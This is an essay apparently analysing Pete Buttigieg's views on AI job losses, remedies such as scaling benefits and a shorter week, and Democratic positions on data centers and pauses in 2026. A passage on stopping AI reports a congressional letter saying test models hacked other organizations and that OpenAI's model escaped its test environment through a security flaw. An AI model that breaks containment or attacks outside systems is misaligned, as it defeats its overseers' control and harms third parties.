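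Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in July 2026 that AI had not had a significant effect on the American labor market. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that unemployment was 4.2 percent that June and had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often give to Anthropic's model, Claude, than among other workers (*Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, but he did see weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI.

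His evidence is strong against Amodei's timetable and weaker against Buttigieg's. Statistics on unemployment by occupation leave out graduates who have never had a job, because they have no previous occupation. If AI mainly removes first jobs, those statistics would be a poor measure of its effect. But losing half of all entry-level jobs would still raise the overall unemployment rate, unless millions of young people stopped looking for work or found other work.

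### How fast AI spreads

David Sacks, a technology investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI, dismissed this kind of forecast two weeks after the NPR interview. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, quotes him calling predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself" (AGI is AI that can do anything a person can). Sacks pointed out that people had to give models context, prompt them repeatedly and check their output. He also repeated the saying that you won't lose your job to AI but to someone who uses it better.

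That saying is little comfort to a beginner. If an experienced lawyer with AI can do the document review that used to keep three new associates busy, the associates have lost out to someone who uses AI better, and the firm still needs fewer of them. Checking a model's work also takes experience, so that work goes to people who already have jobs. Sacks's other points described the models of mid-2025, and AI agents can now do much longer tasks with less supervision.

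The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a stronger argument for expecting slow change. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology," which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, separates inventing better models from making useful products, and both from the much slower process of changing how organizations work. Electricity, their main example, did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers before electric motors gave them much advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too. They note that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

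Those usage figures are now old, and an office worker can open an AI model on an existing computer without anyone redesigning the building. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about organizations holds up fairly well. Much of the knowledge people need at a company isn't written down, and they learn it by working there. This would explain why, in the ADP records, experienced workers have kept their jobs while the young, who know mostly what they learned from courses and textbooks, have not. The slow pace of reorganization doesn't protect the young, because a manager can decide not to hire this year's graduates long before the company has worked out how to reorganize around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that copywriters and translators have already lost many jobs.

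Amodei has wavered between the two views. In May 2026, according to Lichtenberg, he suggested that if AI did 90 percent of a job, people would do the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. This saves jobs only if customers want far more of the product once it gets cheaper. Markets also need time to adjust. In June he again warned that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

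Some economists who doubted that AI would change much have moved partway toward Buttigieg's view. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, said in July 2026 that the recent acceleration had surprised him. He still called Amodei's claim about entry-level jobs "unrealistic", but thought AI could "definitely" do 10 percent of jobs within ten years, according to Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*. Ten percent of American jobs is about 16 million, more than a hundred times the loss in Midwest auto parts. Acemoglu was talking about what AI could do, and employers may not replace everyone they could. Even so, the losses could be much larger than the Midwest's, though spread over a decade instead of three or four years.

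That same week, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including Acemoglu and 15 other Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Buttigieg had written something similar in June 2025, but the signatories allowed ten years for AI to become "radically more powerful" and did not estimate how many jobs would be lost.

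By 2026 Buttigieg had dropped the number as well, at least when he spoke to the Harvard Political Review. He admitted that nobody knows the size or speed of the change, and said the country should expect "at minimum" as much job disruption as the industrial Midwest had when he was growing up, "and potentially much more". He had once multiplied the Midwest's disruption by ten or a hundred, but now he used it as his lower limit. In jobs, that limit is very low, since the auto losses in the table come to between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of today's employment and would barely show in national statistics. This forecast is much more likely to be right than the one about half of entry-level jobs, but a loss as small as the lower limit would not need a response on the scale of the New Deal, and he put no probability on the "much more".

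## What he proposed and how far the party followed

Buttigieg no longer claimed to know how many jobs AI would take, so he needed remedies that would work whether the number was small or large. He told the Harvard Political Review that the best responses "will scale with the level of disruption", and that the best policies would use some of the wealth AI creates to cushion the people it hurts. These are his most developed ideas about displacement, but as he described them, neither is something Congress could vote on.

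### The remedies

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a report on AI and work, sorts policies into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Taken in their ordinary sense, a brake slows AI down, a steer pushes people toward better uses of it, a buffer supports those who lose out, and a shift changes how the economy divides work and income. This reading gives a way to sort Buttigieg's remedies.

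| Remedy | When he named it | Type | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety regulation, later on the model of nuclear energy or aviation | July 2025, September 2026 | Brake | Which agency, what it would license, its budget |
| AI to automate paperwork in government and health care | February 2026 | Steer, loosely | Any help for the clerks it replaces |
| Policies that scale with the disruption | 2026, before the midterms | Buffer | The trigger, the benefit, the cost |
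| AI's new wealth used to cushion workers | 2026, before the midterms | Buffer | The tax, and who gets the money |
| A shorter work week with more money | July 2025 and 2026 | Shift | Any law or incentive to bring it about |

The government's Extended Benefits program already scales with disruption. When unemployment in a state passes a set level, people there who have used up their unemployment insurance get more weeks of payments without another vote in Congress. That would suit Buttigieg, who expects AI to move faster than Congress. But in most states the trigger counts only people who are already drawing benefits, so it would miss new graduates. A trigger based on the employment rate for people under 25 would account for them. It would also take effect in an ordinary recession, which seems acceptable, since graduates who can't find work need help whatever the cause.

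If AI removed 10 million entry-level jobs, a broad reading of Buttigieg's 2025 forecast, paying each affected person $20,000 a year would cost the government $200 billion a year. That is about two fifths of what the federal corporate income tax raises. AI's new wealth is also hard to tax while companies are still investing heavily. The tax law that Trump signed in July 2025 lets them deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, and shareholders owe no tax on a stock's gains until they sell it.

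Buttigieg came closest to naming a source of money in *Pete Buttigieg*, a February 2026 interview with Nick Gillespie of the libertarian magazine Reason. He wanted giant corporations to pay more than zero in taxes and very wealthy people to pay at least as large a share as teachers and firefighters, without taxes so high that they hurt growth. But he was answering a question about the national debt, and money used to reduce the deficit can't also support displaced workers. Other Democrats have tied a tax directly to AI. In May 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts proposed taxing AI companies and data centers, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026).

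Buttigieg hopes for a shorter work week but has not explained what would lead employers to offer it. If they cut the standard week from 40 hours to 32 and kept weekly pay the same, each hour of work would cost them 25 percent more. AI would have to raise output per hour by 25 percent to keep labor costs per unit of output from rising, and by more if workers were also to earn more. Even then, employers could keep the gain as profit. Congress could encourage a shorter week by requiring overtime pay after 32 hours, as Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed in 2024. But a shorter week would do little for a graduate without a job unless employers hired more people to fill the missing hours.

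Buttigieg's idea for automating paperwork may work against his other aims. He told Gillespie that he was "concerned to the point of being skeptical" about AI, but that it could speed up the bureaucracy and lower the cost of health care, where he thinks too much money goes to administration. He is probably right about the waste, but processing claims and handling forms are common first jobs in an office, so the savings would come partly from cutting jobs for the young workers he wants to protect.

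His 2020 campaign had a more concrete proposal for young people, which was to expand paid national service to a million places by 2026. He presented it mainly as a way to bring Americans from different backgrounds together. As a response to AI, it would give a tenth of those 10 million people a job and a first entry on their résumés, and the government could add places as the need grew.

His two models for safety regulation, nuclear energy and aviation, are regulated quite differently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each reactor, and American utilities have started building very few since the 1970s, partly because licensing is slow and expensive. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an airplane's design, and the manufacturer can then build thousands. Buttigieg oversaw the aviation agency as transportation secretary, and he pointed out to Gillespie that the country had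 gone about 15 years without a death in an airline crash. But the agency also let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes of that plane killed 346 people abroad. An AI regulator would depend on AI companies' expertise at least as much as the aviation agency depended on Boeing's.

### Whether anyone could stop AI

These remedies assume that companies in the United States, China and elsewhere will keep building more capable AI. Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, doesn't accept that. In August 2026 he called on AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates whether they agreed (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). None embraced the idea, and about half, including Buttigieg, did not respond.

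On September 23, Sanders introduced a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, "Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'"). The bill would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits (Reason, November 2026, "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI"). Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, is Sanders's partner in the House. In November, he called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

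The main argument for stopping is that some mistakes are permanent, and no later law could undo a disaster. In an August letter released by Casar's office (2026), Casar and other members told House Speaker Mike Johnson that test models at OpenAI and Anthropic had recently hacked other organizations. OpenAI's model had reportedly escaped its test environment by exploiting a previously unknown security flaw. If companies can't reliably contain their current models, they have little reason to be confident that they can contain much more capable ones.

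Buttigieg's own argument about jobs provides a second reason to slow AI down. If the danger to workers comes largely from AI's speed, a slowdown would address that danger directly and give Congress time to write the policies he wants.

The best argument against an American halt is that Chinese companies might carry on, in which case the dangers would arrive anyway and the United States would have less say over them. Trump made a version of this argument on September 13, when he said he didn't want to cede the American edge (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Two days later, Senator Mark Warner took a middle position, arguing that the country could have stronger safety rules without losing the race (PBS News, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026).

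The point about China is strong against a permanent ban that only the United States adopts, but much weaker against a temporary pause that both countries accept, since the Chinese government has its own reasons to fear AI that nobody controls. Each country would need to verify the other's compliance, which is difficult but not hopeless while the most advanced training still needs huge data centers full of scarce chips. The chips would also give Washington some leverage, but Beeton cites reporting from November that the Trump administration had worked to transfer hundreds of thousands of powerful chips to parties that supplied the Chinese military.

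Governments and companies can stop parts of AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that the company had temporarily paused some training, and New York passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centers. Buttigieg's aviation model implies more power to stop things than his other remedies do. China was the first to ground the 737 MAX, and U.S. regulators kept it grounded for 20 months. An AI agency with similar powers could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, even if it couldn't halt the technology everywhere.

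A pause would leave Buttigieg's main problem largely unsolved. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell with models that companies have already released, and a ban on superintelligence would leave those in use. Casar seems to recognize this, since he has also called for an AI tax to "slow down job loss", according to Punchbowl News. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago and the only possible candidate to answer Axios's question directly, said, "A pause is fine — but then what?" He was thinking of energy, but the question also applies to jobs.

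### How often he raised the subject

Buttigieg promised in his June 2025 post to have "much more to say about this in the months ahead." He returned to it in Traverse City, at Duke and with The New York Times, but usually as one subject among several. In the ninety-minute Ford School interview that September, AI was mentioned only once, in passing, though Swisher is best known for covering technology. It did not come up in his long interview with NOTUS in June 2026. He raised it himself with Gillespie, but as a way to make government cheaper.

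Interviewers choose most of the questions, so these counts are only rough evidence of his priorities. He ranks the cost of living first, along with a government that works, and he could also say that AI belongs under the cost of living, because he wants people to see it as part of everyday life. But someone who thinks AI may soon be a president's most important task would normally have said what the president should do about it. Less than three months after Buttigieg's post, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, another possible candidate, published a roadmap in which he warned of 12 million "job transitions" by 2030 (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Kelly Releases AI for America*, 2025). Kelly has a Senate staff to write such plans, but Buttigieg's remedies are still scattered across interviews although he has a large readership on Substack.

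Buttigieg was most forceful in his Meet the Press interview on Sunday, September 13, 2026, which also covered the Supreme Court and his plans for 2028 (Curtis, 2026, *Here's More From Pete Buttigieg's Interview With Meet the Press*). In the clip Rupar posted, he answered Johnson's warning against moving too quickly with "You know what is moving quickly? AI", and asked what Congress had been doing all this time.

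Johnson had pressed for speed in building AI. In a March speech published by Speaker Johnson's office (2026), he said that "inaction is unacceptable" and promised to "regulate only where we must". In August, he received Casar's letter asking for immediate hearings with AI executives. But at the start of September, House Republicans were playing down the chance of any AI work that month, according to Semafor's *House Republicans may stick around* (2026).

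### The party's shift in 2026

Democrats had no common position on AI when the year began. Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025) describes one camp that wanted to embrace it, to beat China and win the jobs that come with data centers. Three governors with national ambitions, JB Pritzker of Illinois, Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Wes Moore of Maryland, had acted on that view by offering generous terms to attract data centers. By February 2026 all three were retreating, according to Axios' *Top '28 Dems retreat on AI* (2026). Shapiro had once boasted that Amazon's decision to build in Pennsylvania proved his administration could "work at the speed of business". He later signed an order putting more rules on developers, according to McDowell News' *Data center issue splits Dems ahead of midterms*.

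Voters drove much of this. They complained about electricity bills, noise and pollution, and in a Fox News poll that Axios cited in August, 70 percent opposed an AI data center in their own community. In February, Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) also found that a growing number of congressional candidates were putting AI regulation at the center of their campaigns.

Positions on data centers crossed party lines. In Ohio, Amy Acton, the Democratic candidate for governor, proposed a "conditional moratorium", and her Republican opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, wanted data center companies to pay nearby residents' power bills, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026). In Michigan, the Republican nominee for the Senate seat that Buttigieg had decided not to seek backed a one-year moratorium. The state's Democratic governor, Gretchen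 Whitmer, had approved an expansion of data centers, which Representative Rashida Tlaib, a fellow Democrat, called "disgusting". By late August, Climate Power, an environmental group, was urging the national party committees to seize on the backlash. Its memo did not specify whether that meant enforced guardrails or a temporary moratorium, according to Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026).

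Catastrophic risk became a campaign issue only in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Within a day, his post had more than 70 million views, according to OPB. Ten days after the resignation, Associated Press' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (2026) described potential candidates hurrying to respond. Many of them had declined to answer Axios's questions in August. Industry leaders were also asking for rules by then, but neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to write them, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

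AI mattered in the November midterms, but it probably wasn't why Democrats won. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on Election Day, 42 percent of registered voters called limiting data center construction very important or their most important issue (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Where the candidates stand on AI*). But AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (Transformer, November 2026). Campaign groups that favored safety rules did well and the industry's groups did poorly, so strong legislation is now much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

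The party did much of what Buttigieg had asked for in 2025. It started to treat AI as urgent, and voters worried about their electricity bills were treating it as part of everyday life. But he had wanted the focus to be on work and wealth, and most Democrats turned first to data centers and then to the risk of catastrophe. There is also little sign that he caused the shift. Axios credits Sanders with a record of shaping the debate, since he was the first member of Congress to back a data center moratorium, in late 2025, when most Democrats who were asked about it rejected it.

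### Buttigieg and his rivals

Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in the House, is probably the rival closest to Buttigieg on AI, and he has been more specific. The day after Coxon resigned, Khanna called for a federal agency like those for nuclear power and airplanes, the same comparison Buttigieg made that Sunday. He also called for criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification, hearings with AI researchers, and protection for engineers who report dangers. His jobs plan is called "Work for America." He supports pausing data center construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, a change from his earlier position.

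Unlike Buttigieg, who can only make proposals, California governor Gavin Newsom can act on AI. He responded to Coxon by signing two bills on independent assessments and audits of AI models. He has been less convincing on workers. Labor organizations dismissed his executive order because it mostly called for studying AI's effects on workers, and Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's union federation, called Khanna's plan "way more developed". Buttigieg's ideas about displacement are open to the same criticism, since a policy that scales with the disruption can't help anyone until someone sets the payments.

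Pritzker, who had already revoked Illinois's tax breaks for data centers, responded to Coxon with a safety agenda of his own. Senator Chris Murphy wants regulation that lets research continue "in a way that doesn't destroy us", which is close to Buttigieg's position. Beeton points out that Buttigieg holds no office and so lacks the platform that Pritzker and Murphy have for announcing policy. But that doesn't explain why his proposals lack detail, since Emanuel holds no office either and still told Axios what he thought of a pause.

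Buttigieg's focus on jobs might matter more in a general election. Vice President JD Vance, a leading Republican prospect, has said that AI "will never replace human beings", and he expects it to raise wages if regulators stay out of the way. Buttigieg has argued the opposite since 2025. The contrast could disappear on data centers, where Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, worries that Vance will back a moratorium before most Democrats do. Vance would find it harder to adopt Buttigieg's position on job displacement, because he would have to give up his claim that AI won't replace people.
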